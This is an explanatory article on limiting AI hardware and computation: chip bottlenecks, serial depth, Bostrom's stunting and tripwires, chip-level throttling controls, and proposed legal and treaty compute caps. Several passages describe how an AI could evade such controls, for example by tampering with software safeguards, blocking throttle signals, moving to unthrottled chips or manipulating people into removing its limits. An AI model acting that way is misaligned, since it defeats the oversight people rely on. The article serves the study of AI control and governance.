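# Limiting the Hardware and Computation Available to AI: Does It Reduce Risk, and Would the Limits Last?

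## What can be limited: operations, memory, links, speed and depth

Several groups of researchers have proposed making artificial intelligence safer by limiting its hardware or computation. Some would limit the number or speed of chips, their memory, or the links between them. Others would cap the total number of operations that go into a model, or the number of steps it can take before it writes something a person can read. Most of these proposals concern large language models, the programs that read and write text in services such as ChatGPT.

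Hardware is a target for limits because it is hard to copy. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a February 2024 summary of a report by nineteen experts, says that somebody has to physically possess chips and data centres, while people can duplicate data and algorithms endlessly. A handful of companies also dominate the supply chain for the most powerful chips. Haydn Belfield, who co-led the report, called computing hardware "visible, quantifiable" and compared controlling it to regulating nuclear supplies. One of the report's ideas, which he and his co-authors described as exploratory, was a built-in limit on how many other chips each chip can connect with.

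### What a chip does for a language model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the chip sends the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own share of the parameters and passes the result to the next. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Llama 3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook on running such models.

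A chip stores the model's parameters in its memory and does the arithmetic in its cores, so every forward pass moves a lot of data from memory to cores. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move from its memory per second. A model too big for one chip's memory must be split across several, and the links between those chips, called the interconnect, carry intermediate results so that the chips work as one machine.

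A chip runs a language model in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and these take up more memory as the text gets longer.

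Training sets a model's parameters, and running the model doesn't change them. During training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters a little after each batch. As in prefill, the chips handle many tokens at once, but training needs far more memory. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the same textbook, estimates that training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for the training software's own records and about 2.5 TB for intermediate results. Running the finished model takes 26 GB for the parameters, plus the stored context. Google used 6,144 chips to train its PaLM model, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

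Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Limiting speed is a poor substitute for limiting total operations, and vice versa. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a chip a tenth as fast performs the same number in ten days.

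### Serial and parallel steps

Addressing a hundred wedding invitations is a parallel computation, in which no step needs another's result. A hundred friends who take one each can finish in the time it takes to address a single envelope. A treasure hunt in which each clue is hidden where the last one points is a serial computation. A hundred friends would finish it no faster than one, since nobody can look for clue eight before reading clue seven.

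Computer scientists describe a job by its work, the total number of steps, and its depth (or span), the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. The envelopes have work of 100 and depth of 1, while the hunt has work of 20 and depth of 20. *Scheduling Parallel Computations*, a set of Princeton University course notes, explains span as the time a job would take with infinitely many processors. Adding hardware can get through the work faster, but it can't reduce the depth.

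It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of problem one has. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, uses the example of balls bouncing in a box. For one ball, a formula gives the position after ten seconds without following the bounces. With five balls, each collision depends on the earlier ones, so the only way to find the positions is to work through the collisions in order.

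The number of layers fixes the depth of a single forward pass, however many chips share the work. Complexity theory has formal results on what a computation of fixed depth cannot do, though they rest on an unproven conjecture. Liu and his co-authors point out that a language model gets longer serial computation by writing, because each new token adds another forward pass. This is one reason models now write a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering.

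A person can also read those written steps. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent steps a model can take without passing through readable text. In an ordinary model, the number of layers limits this depth. The depth is greater in a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before writing a token, and in a model with latent reasoning, which carries its reasoning from step to step in internal numbers instead of text.

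### Seven quantities to limit

| Quantity | Measure | What a limit would do to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | FLOP | In training, it holds down the model's size or the amount of text it learns from; in use, it rations how much the model can read and write |
| Operations per second | FLOP/s | It stretches out training and the reading of long prompts, and hardly touches a single stream of writing |
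| Memory | GB | It forces a smaller model, a coarser storage of the parameters or a shorter context |
| Memory bandwidth | TB/s | It slows each stream of writing, nearly in proportion |
| Number of chips | Count | It reduces how large a model developers can train in a given time, and how many copies can run at once |
| Interconnect | GB/s, and delay per message | It keeps many chips from working as one machine, which hurts large training runs and large models most |
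| Depth between readable outputs | Dependent steps | It pushes long reasoning out into text |

A regulator or manufacturer could impose several of these limits permanently, through a chip's design, or temporarily, by throttling the chip (deliberately slowing it while it runs).

The limits interact. Llama 3-70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 70 GB at 8, so an 80 GB memory limit excludes only the 16-bit version. Limits on speed have the most surprising effects, so a worked example helps.

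### One model on one chip

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB and fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. NVIDIA lists the chip with 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. This example rounds its arithmetic speed to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI gives about 990 trillion for dense matrix multiplication, the kind needed here, and Modal gives 989 trillion. NVIDIA's specification lists 1,979 trillion at 16-bit precision, with an asterisk.

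To write one token in one stream of text, the chip has to move all the parameters out of memory once:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds, or about 48 tokens a second.

The arithmetic is quick by comparison. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 140 billion operations:

140 billion FLOP ÷ 1,000 trillion FLOP/s = 0.14 milliseconds, or about 7,000 tokens a second.

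The chip can load parameters and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. A single stream runs at 48 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The figure of 7,000 tokens a second is a total over many streams. Once the chip has loaded a parameter from memory, it can use it for a whole batch of texts, belonging to different users or to different copies of one assistant. About 150 streams would keep the arithmetic units busy, but no stream would run faster than it would alone.

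Cutting the chip's arithmetic to a tenth would leave the single stream at 48 tokens a second, though the chip would have enough arithmetic for only about 15 streams at that speed, down from 150. Arithmetic would have to fall about 150-fold before it slowed a single stream, whereas halving the memory bandwidth would slow that stream to 24 tokens a second. But the tenfold cut in arithmetic would raise the minimum time to read an 8,000-token prompt from 1.1 seconds to 11, and a training run would take roughly ten times as long.

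This is a rough bound, and its largest omission is the stored context. *How To Scale Your Model* puts that at about 160 kB per token for Llama 3-70B, or 5.3 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. The chip must also read this context for every new token, which slows the single stream from 48 to about 44 tokens a second. The omission matters much more for the large batch. Only 10 GB of memory is left after the parameters are loaded, so 150 streams would get about 400 tokens of context each, too few for a serious service on one chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that when contexts are long, the stored context takes up about as much memory as the parameters or more, and limits writing speed. However, *SPAD* (2025) modelled an H100 and found that arithmetic begins to matter in decode when batches are large.

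The example also leaves out other factors, some of which would raise the result and some of which would lower it. It assumes that every parameter takes part in every token, whereas many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* describes a partial way round the bound called speculative decoding, which gets several tokens out of one pass of the large model and can as much as double the speed. As a check on the sum above, the same analysis gives 24 milliseconds as the time needed to read the H100's entire 80 GB, which corresponds to 42 tokens a second.

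Newer chips have a similar ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. Modal lists NVIDIA's later B200 at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and 8 TB/s, or 281 operations per byte moved, compared with 295 for the H100. Over the longer run, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.3 years, while bandwidth took about four. Bandwidth is also becoming a greater constraint as usage changes, because models that reason at length spend more of their time in decode, as *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports.

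Splitting a model over more chips can speed up a single stream by combining their bandwidth. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for Llama 3-70B on chips somewhat better than the H100. Eight chips gave one user 486 tokens a second and 128 gave about 2,100, so sixteen times the hardware produced a little over four times the speed. Delay in the links limits the gain. The calculation assumes that the chips synchronise three times in each of the 80 layers, at 1.5 microseconds a time, which adds 0.36 milliseconds per token, while reading the memory takes only about 0.14. Epoch AI cites a much longer base delay of 30 microseconds for such an exchange on an actual H100 server. To slow down one very fast AI, it might therefore be better to target the delay in the links than the arithmetic.

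### Slower, less able, easier to read

A limit on compute can make an AI system slower, make it less able or make its reasoning easier to read, and it can easily do one of these without the others.

Halving the memory bandwidth in the example only slows the model down. A chain of thought of 100,000 tokens takes 70 minutes instead of 35, but the tokens are the same, so the model can still work out anything it could before. The slowdown matters if people need time to step in, or if the system faces a deadline or a faster rival. It helps little if the worry is that the model knows how to do something dangerous.

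A ceiling on training compute is meant to address that worry. With the same training methods, less compute generally produces a weaker model. Running that model on faster chips does not make up for what it never learned, though letting it reason for longer may close part of the gap. The weaker model may well run faster than a stronger one, because it has fewer parameters to load.

A limit on depth between readable outputs need not change speed or ability if the model would have written out its reasoning anyway. The limit makes the reasoning happen in text that people can read, although the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Limits on hardware don't make reasoning more readable, and may make it less so, because developers whose models write slowly have a reason to pack more computation into each token.

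Some people would restrict the arithmetic, memory, bandwidth and links of the machine that any single AI runs on, to keep the AI from becoming too fast or too capable for people to control. Others want a compute cap, a legal or treaty limit on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a model, so that dangerous abilities arrive later or not at all. A third group cares more about the form of computation than the amount, and would keep opaque serial depth short so that long reasoning has to appear in text. Sceptics think that all of these limits have the wrong target or will not last. They argue that algorithmic progress makes any fixed limit less effective, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. They also argue that a limit can create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or unapplied methods that allows a sudden jump in ability once the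 limit ends.

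## The case for restricting the machine a single AI runs on

One way to keep control of an AI is to run it on a weak machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this stunting in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His examples in chapter 9 include slow hardware, a small memory and restrictions on the information that reaches the AI. He counts stunting as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as opposed to methods that shape what it wants.

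Bostrom was cautious about this approach. A summary of the chapter by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes his objection as a dilemma. An AI that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, but one that is stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicap, for example by finding a way to make itself more intelligent. Developers would have to find a level between the two without knowing how wide the usable range is.

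He also pointed out that stunting one AI doesn't stop somebody else from building one without the same limits. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but isn't a solution in itself. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might still do a lot of useful work or help people reach a more stable situation.

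Bostrom did see a use for hardware limits while an AI is under development. Developers could raise the limit in steps and test the system at each level, and the limit would slow the system's growth in ability. Others have wanted to rely on hardware limits much more heavily.

### Human limits as the target

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to work out how much the abilities of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) need to be limited. An AGI is a system that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, and they would make it no more capable than an average person. They call a deliberate limitation that brings a machine down to human ability at a task "artificial stupidity". Game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that the player has time to react. Trazzi and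 Yampolskiy reason that people would keep control of an AI at or below their own level because it would not be clever enough to manipulate them into removing its limits.

They recommend these limits on the hardware:

- They consider more than 10 GB of long-term storage unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes about 12 GB and an AI that carried it around would have human knowledge permanently to hand. They would prefer far less, perhaps the 10 million bits that Alan Turing thought practicable in 1950 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation.
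- They would cut working memory to two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, because people can hold only about seven things in mind.
- The AI should retrieve data from storage more slowly than a person remembers. They give no figure for this, since nobody has a clear estimate of how much the brain retrieves per second.
- The AI should pause before it responds. The brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, and people take longer to decide when there are more possibilities to choose between, so the AI should too.
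- Operations per second should not exceed the brain's, for which they cite an upper estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁷.
- They want to restrict clock speed, the rate at which a processor takes its steps, but they don't set a figure. Brain rhythms run at around 10 cycles a second, and they doubt that a conventional computer could think in real time at that rate, because the brain does so much more in parallel.

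These limits are very uneven when applied to current hardware. The H100 in the earlier example performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the ceiling on operations would allow an AI a hundred H100s. The 70-billion-parameter model in that example would need seven times the storage allowed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also had little trust in the count of operations. They note that evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and that a better-designed mind might get far more out of each operation. They conclude that developers would have to specify the AI's algorithms and structure as well.

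The hardware limits also depend on software restrictions that keep the AI from rewriting its own code, upgrading its machine or buying computing power online. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also give the AI some human biases, such as the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long things will take), in the hope that these would make any takeover plan fail.

They acknowledge several weaknesses in the scheme. It assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. Preventing self-improvement may be very hard, and may conflict with keeping the AI open to correction. Such tight limits may make general intelligence impossible, and the design offers no path to a safe superintelligence. Yampolskiy nevertheless returned to the idea in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), which discusses artificial stupidity as one of two rival approaches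 to long-term AI safety.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that an AI held to human speed could still be much smarter than any human. They take the point from Bostrom, who distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones.

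Clock speed matters mainly for speed superintelligence. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. A mind that used the whole of that difference would experience the outside world as almost motionless, and nobody could step in before it acted. Sandberg (2018) lists "gaps between oversight and system speed" among the risks of faster computation. Today's language models fall far short of using the whole difference because each token takes billions of operations. Still, the H100's single stream of 48 tokens a second is several times faster than a person reads, which already makes it awkward to supervise. The speed of such a model's thought depends more on memory bandwidth and delays between chips than on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

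Collective superintelligence depends on the number of copies, which depends on how many chips there are and how many streams each can serve. The tenfold cut in the H100's arithmetic limited the number of copies, because it reduced how many streams the chip could serve but not the speed of each.

Neither kind of limit affects quality much, since quality depends more on the model's size and training. A memory limit restricts size, and a legal or treaty ceiling on training compute would restrict both.

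Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, for instance if a very fast AI used its time to design a smarter one. A limit aimed at one form can therefore delay the others but can't prevent them permanently.

*Superintelligence 5* gives a reason to worry more about how fast minds think than about how many there are. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching together will be only a bit quicker than one. A group has to divide the task and communicate, and it can never finish indivisible work as quickly as one fast mind. A group does have the advantage of variety, according to the notes, because its members may know different things and try different approaches. The argument for limiting speed therefore depends on how much dangerous work is hard to divide.

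### Research that has to happen in order

AI research itself might be hard to divide. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, argues this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Once AI systems can do research, the number of artificial researchers could grow enormously. In standard growth models, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

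He adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is an example. In his model:

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that current methods can use at once)

The outcome depends on how fast those methods improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, AI research that feeds on its own results can accelerate explosively, which is the conventional result. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

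AI research faces this constraint partly because researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they avoid duplicating one another's plans and learn from one another's results. Experiments also limit the pace, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment requires something else, such as faster chips.

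Trammell's model implies that when research requires a long sequence of experiments, limiting the speed of chips would slow it down but limiting their number might not, though he does not argue for hardware limits himself. Suppose a project needs fifty experiments in a row, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the last. A laboratory that lost half its chips would still finish in fifty days if it had enough left to run one experiment at full speed. If every chip ran at half speed, the project would take a hundred days.

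It is far from certain that research will be like this. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to use them in parallel. AI agents may also be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its code and records. If they have plenty of independent work to do, halving the number of chips slows them about as much as halving the speed. Trammell says the question has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

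### Slowing a chip on command

A permanent speed limit would slow harmless uses along with dangerous ones. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and two colleagues (2026) propose controls that would leave a chip at full speed until someone had a reason to slow it. They argue that a capable enough AI could tamper with software safeguards because they run on the same machine as the AI. It could not tamper with a shutdown of the whole chip, but a shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure there is a threat. Controls built into the chip's circuits could slow it by degrees.

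Nobody has built such a chip. Ma and Forzani tested their controls on a simulated A100, the H100's predecessor, using software that models the chip one clock cycle at a time. They ran matrix multiplications on it, which make up most of the work in a language model. The prefill test processed 4,096 tokens together, and the decode test processed 128.

The controls act on the chip's memory system, which has several levels. Main memory is large and comparatively slow. The L2 cache sits between main memory and the cores. It is smaller and faster, and it keeps copies of recent data for all the cores to use. Each core also has its own small store, called shared memory because the tasks running on that core share it.

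Ma and Forzani tried ten controls. They reduced most resources in steps, down to one eighth of the normal amount, and lengthened delays up to eightfold. They measured performance as one divided by running time, so an 80% loss means a job takes five times as long.

| Control, at its strongest setting | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower clock for the network inside the chip | 87% | 59% | |
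| Slower clock for the L2 cache | 70% | 30% | |
| Slower clock for main memory | 60% | 68% | |
| Longer delay (latency) in the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | Yes |
| Longer delay in main memory | 12% | 36% | |
| Less bandwidth from shared memory | 63% | 17% | Yes |
| Less bandwidth from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | Yes |
| Less bandwidth from main memory | 34% | 51% | |
| Smaller L2 cache, with fewer sets | 71% | 1% | |
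| Smaller L2 cache, with lower associativity | 80% | 3% | Yes |

The L2 cache is divided into rows, called sets. The address of a piece of data determines its row, and the data can go into any of the 16 slots in that row. Associativity is the number of slots per row, and the control that reduces it closes all but two at its strongest setting. Removing whole rows saves as much space, but it changes where all the data belongs and overcrowds some rows. Performance fell erratically as a result, so Ma and Forzani rejected that control. They also set aside the three clock controls, which are powerful but slow down all kinds of work.

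A longer cache delay slows decode but barely affects prefill, while a smaller cache mainly slows prefill. In prefill, the chip applies each parameter to thousands of tokens, so its cores keep reusing the same data in the L2 cache. If the cache is too small, the chip has to fetch that data from main memory repeatedly. A longer delay barely matters, because the cores always have other arithmetic to do while the data is on its way. In decode, the chip applies each parameter to only one token per stream, so the cores run out of arithmetic and sit idle while they wait. A smaller cache makes little difference in decode because the chip has little data to reuse.

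Which control works best depends on how many tokens the chip handles together. Ma and Forzani found that the L2 delay was the most effective control for small numbers of tokens, but that the other three overtook it somewhere between 512 and 1,024. A company that ran more than a thousand streams on a chip at once might therefore hardly notice the L2 delay. In Bostrom's terms, the delay would restrain a few fast minds but do little about a large enough crowd. To restrain the crowd, an operator would need the controls on cache size or bandwidth.

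In the H100 example, a single stream slowed in proportion to main-memory bandwidth, so cutting bandwidth to one eighth would have reduced its speed by 87.5%. The same cut slowed the simulated decode job by only 51%, which suggests that the job was using no more than about a quarter of the available bandwidth to begin with. Better-tuned software might use the spare bandwidth to keep more requests in progress and hide part of the added L2 delay. Ma and Forzani think there is little room for this, because the NVIDIA code they used already adapts to the available resources.

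They also estimated the effect on three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, by adding up the running times of the main operations. The pattern was the same, except that the part of decode that reads the stored context was much less sensitive to the L2 delay. Combining controls often added little, because one bottleneck already limited the speed. In prefill, however, combining a smaller L2 cache with slower main memory slowed the chip by more than the product of their separate effects, because the smaller cache made the chip rely more on main memory.

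The four controls need very little extra circuitry. The associativity control needs 5,120 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. The L2 delay needs 10,680, the L2 bandwidth control 10,400, and the shared-memory control none. All four resemble mechanisms that chip designers already know how to build and check. But they would have to be designed into the chip from the start, so they could not be added to chips already in data centres.

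The controls switch in a single clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. In prefill, it took about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory control, 5,000 to 7,000 with the L2 bandwidth control and about 80,000 with the associativity control. The associativity control takes longer because old data in the closed part of the cache stays usable until the program moves on to new data. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds. They don't give a settling time for decode, where the lost time accumulates at the end of the job. They expect most of the delay to come from checking that the order to throttle is genuine.

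To see how the controls would affect other users of the chip, they ran six programs unrelated to language models, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. The three L2 controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. So did the shared-memory control, except on one numerical simulation that relies on shared memory. Switching off cores, the obvious alternative, slowed nearly everything. Six sample programs at their default settings are weak evidence about a working data centre, but in these tests the controls were clearly more selective than switching off cores.

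### The same answer, later

Ma and Forzani measured how long computations take, not what a throttled model can do or how much harm it can cause. Their controls leave the model's parameters unchanged, so a throttled model would produce the same answer if it had enough time. If the H100's single stream slowed by the same 80% as the simulated decode job, it would drop from 48 tokens a second to about 10, and a chain of thought of 100,000 tokens would take nearly three hours instead of 35 minutes. But ten tokens a second is still faster than most people read, and a malicious command of 300 tokens would take half a minute.

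Ma and Forzani define capability as a combination of the quality of a model's output and the speed at which the model produces it, so a slower model counts as less capable. They argue that a throttled AI has two options. It can maintain the quality of its work but take much longer, which gives people time to investigate, or it can maintain its speed by switching to a weaker model, which makes it less of a threat.

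Extra time is useful if somebody already suspects a problem and is ready to investigate. It would help most against an attack that takes the AI many hours of reasoning, and least against one it has already planned. The switch to a weaker model only makes sense for an AI with a deadline or a rival, because an AI that is willing to wait can keep the stronger model.

Adding hardware also weakens the effect. Five chips at a fifth of their normal speed together produce as much text as one chip at full speed. Restoring the speed of a single line of reasoning this way is harder. In the calculation by Davies and colleagues, sixteen times as many chips made one stream only about four times as fast. An AI that could move to unthrottled chips elsewhere would escape the limit entirely. Trazzi and Yampolskiy avoided the same problem by assuming that their AI could not buy computing power online.

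The scheme also depends on assumptions about who controls the throttle. Ma and Forzani allow for an AI agent that can run code and rewrite its own programs, a hostile person with physical access to the chip, or both. But they assume that neither can alter the circuits and that no software can access the settings. They leave it to others to detect misbehaviour. A detector on the chip might send the signal to slow down, though this would require understanding much better what goes on inside models. An outside "trusted authority" could instead send a signal with cryptographic proof of its origin. Ma and Forzani expect that an AI or a hostile person might try to block the signal, which would defeat the throttle because the chip runs at full speed unless it receives the signal.

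An adjustable throttle eases Bostrom's dilemma because developers needn't guess in advance how much to stunt the AI, but they must recognise the right moment to throttle it. Bostrom discussed a similar arrangement called tripwires, tests that shut an AI down when it shows signs of danger. IEET reports that he worried developers would grow impatient with repeated interruptions and undermine the system. A company that loses four fifths of its output at every alarm has a strong reason to make the alarm less sensitive.

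## The case for capping total computation by law or treaty

Bostrom pointed out that limiting one AI's abilities doesn't stop others from building another. A compute cap is meant to address this by binding reckless developers as well as careful ones, and rival countries too if they signed a treaty.

### Why computation is the target

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued for a cap in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). He began by noting that the compute used in the largest training run had grown about 100-million-fold in ten years. Models trained with more compute had become reliably better at predicting text, and had also improved at tasks that seem to have little to do with it. He expected still larger runs to produce new abilities, though nobody could say in advance which ones.

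Aguirre then argues that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Developers can reward a model for giving the right answers, but they have no method for making it care about what people want. He compares such a model to a psychopath who knows what others consider right and can imitate it. He adds that even a perfectly obedient superhuman AI would be dangerous, because rival governments would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it.

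So governments would have to stop such systems before anyone builds them, and computation is the input they can most easily measure. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips, and a few companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Google design them. A government could therefore check compliance with a limit if a handful of companies cooperated. Like Belfield, Aguirre compares computation to nuclear material, which is also scarce and hard to produce.

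He thinks a cap would sacrifice less than people expect. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, so specialised systems like it would fit easily under the limit. People could also raise the cap later if they learned to build stronger systems safely, but it would be extremely hard to withdraw a dangerous system that had already spread.

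The case for a cap depends on compute being a good enough proxy for risk. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre would limit the computation used both to train and to run models. His 2023 essay didn't settle on exact limits but gave 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running a model as examples. The training limit is roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He would count all the computation that went into a model, including what was used to train any earlier models it was built from, so that a developer couldn't evade the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones.

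By 2025 he had raised both figures. Keep the Future Human proposes capping the total compute behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report to a regulator from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of about a thousand H100s. No system had reached the 10²⁷ FLOP cap at the time, and governments could adjust it.

The speed limit has changed much more than the training limit. Aguirre wants a speed limit because people can't supervise a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. In 2023 he used leaked figures for GPT-4, which said that each token required 560 trillion operations, and he estimated that keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second. On those figures, a limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s allows two or three streams of text at human pace, and 10²⁰ allows about 25,000.

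Neither figure controls how fast a single stream runs. As in the H100 example, a limit on FLOP/s mostly restricts how many copies can work at once. Aguirre also mentioned a rule that would limit speed directly by requiring a minimum delay between consecutive computations for systems above a threshold.

To enforce the caps, he would use locks built into the chips. A remote custodian, perhaps the manufacturer, would receive reports of how much computation a large cluster had done and grant permission for the next block. Withholding permission would switch the cluster off. Aguirre would introduce this in stages:

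1. The US government asks companies to stop training runs above the cap.
2. Within a year or so, it requires them to register runs above a hundredth of the cap, and requires chip makers to build in the reporting system.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree on a United Nations agency to oversee training.
4. The agency sets binding limits, and large clusters need its permission to keep running.

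In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption unless the cap is quite low. He would therefore add licensing, and strict legal liability for systems that combine high ability, autonomy and generality. The caps would serve as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence.

A training cap might also make AI easier to understand, though only indirectly. Aguirre hopes that developers who can't train one giant model will combine smaller ones that exchange messages people can read. He says developers would have to design their systems that way deliberately.

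### A treaty with a lower ceiling

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote a full draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier policy paper, had recommended the same ceiling and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it needed.

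States would declare their large concentrations of chips and rehearse stopping a training run in progress. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely.

The draft treaty covers possession and use as well as development, so read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which people were already using. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 counts 16-bit ones, and the treaty has no rule for converting between them.

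### The MIRI agreement

The strictest and most detailed of these plans comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the plan into treaty language with the same thresholds.

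Under the proposed treaty, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run, and the treaty applies the term to any new training of models that predate the treaty. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to report a run in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, hand over their code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could inspect the model during training and order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

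The draft's limit on unmonitored hardware is 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links or work on a job together.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight from | Limit on running models |
|---|---|---|---|
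| Aguirre, 2023 (illustration) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | No speed limit, but a ban on using models above the cap |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | No fixed figure |

### Choosing a number without knowing the right one

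MIRI's paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that it would be preferable to limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, which may be too late. They can estimate the number of operations (FLOP) that training will take before they start, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

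Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to past training runs, and these predict how well a larger model will guess the next word. It is hard to tell from that prediction whether the model could do something like AI research. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both have been improving quickly.

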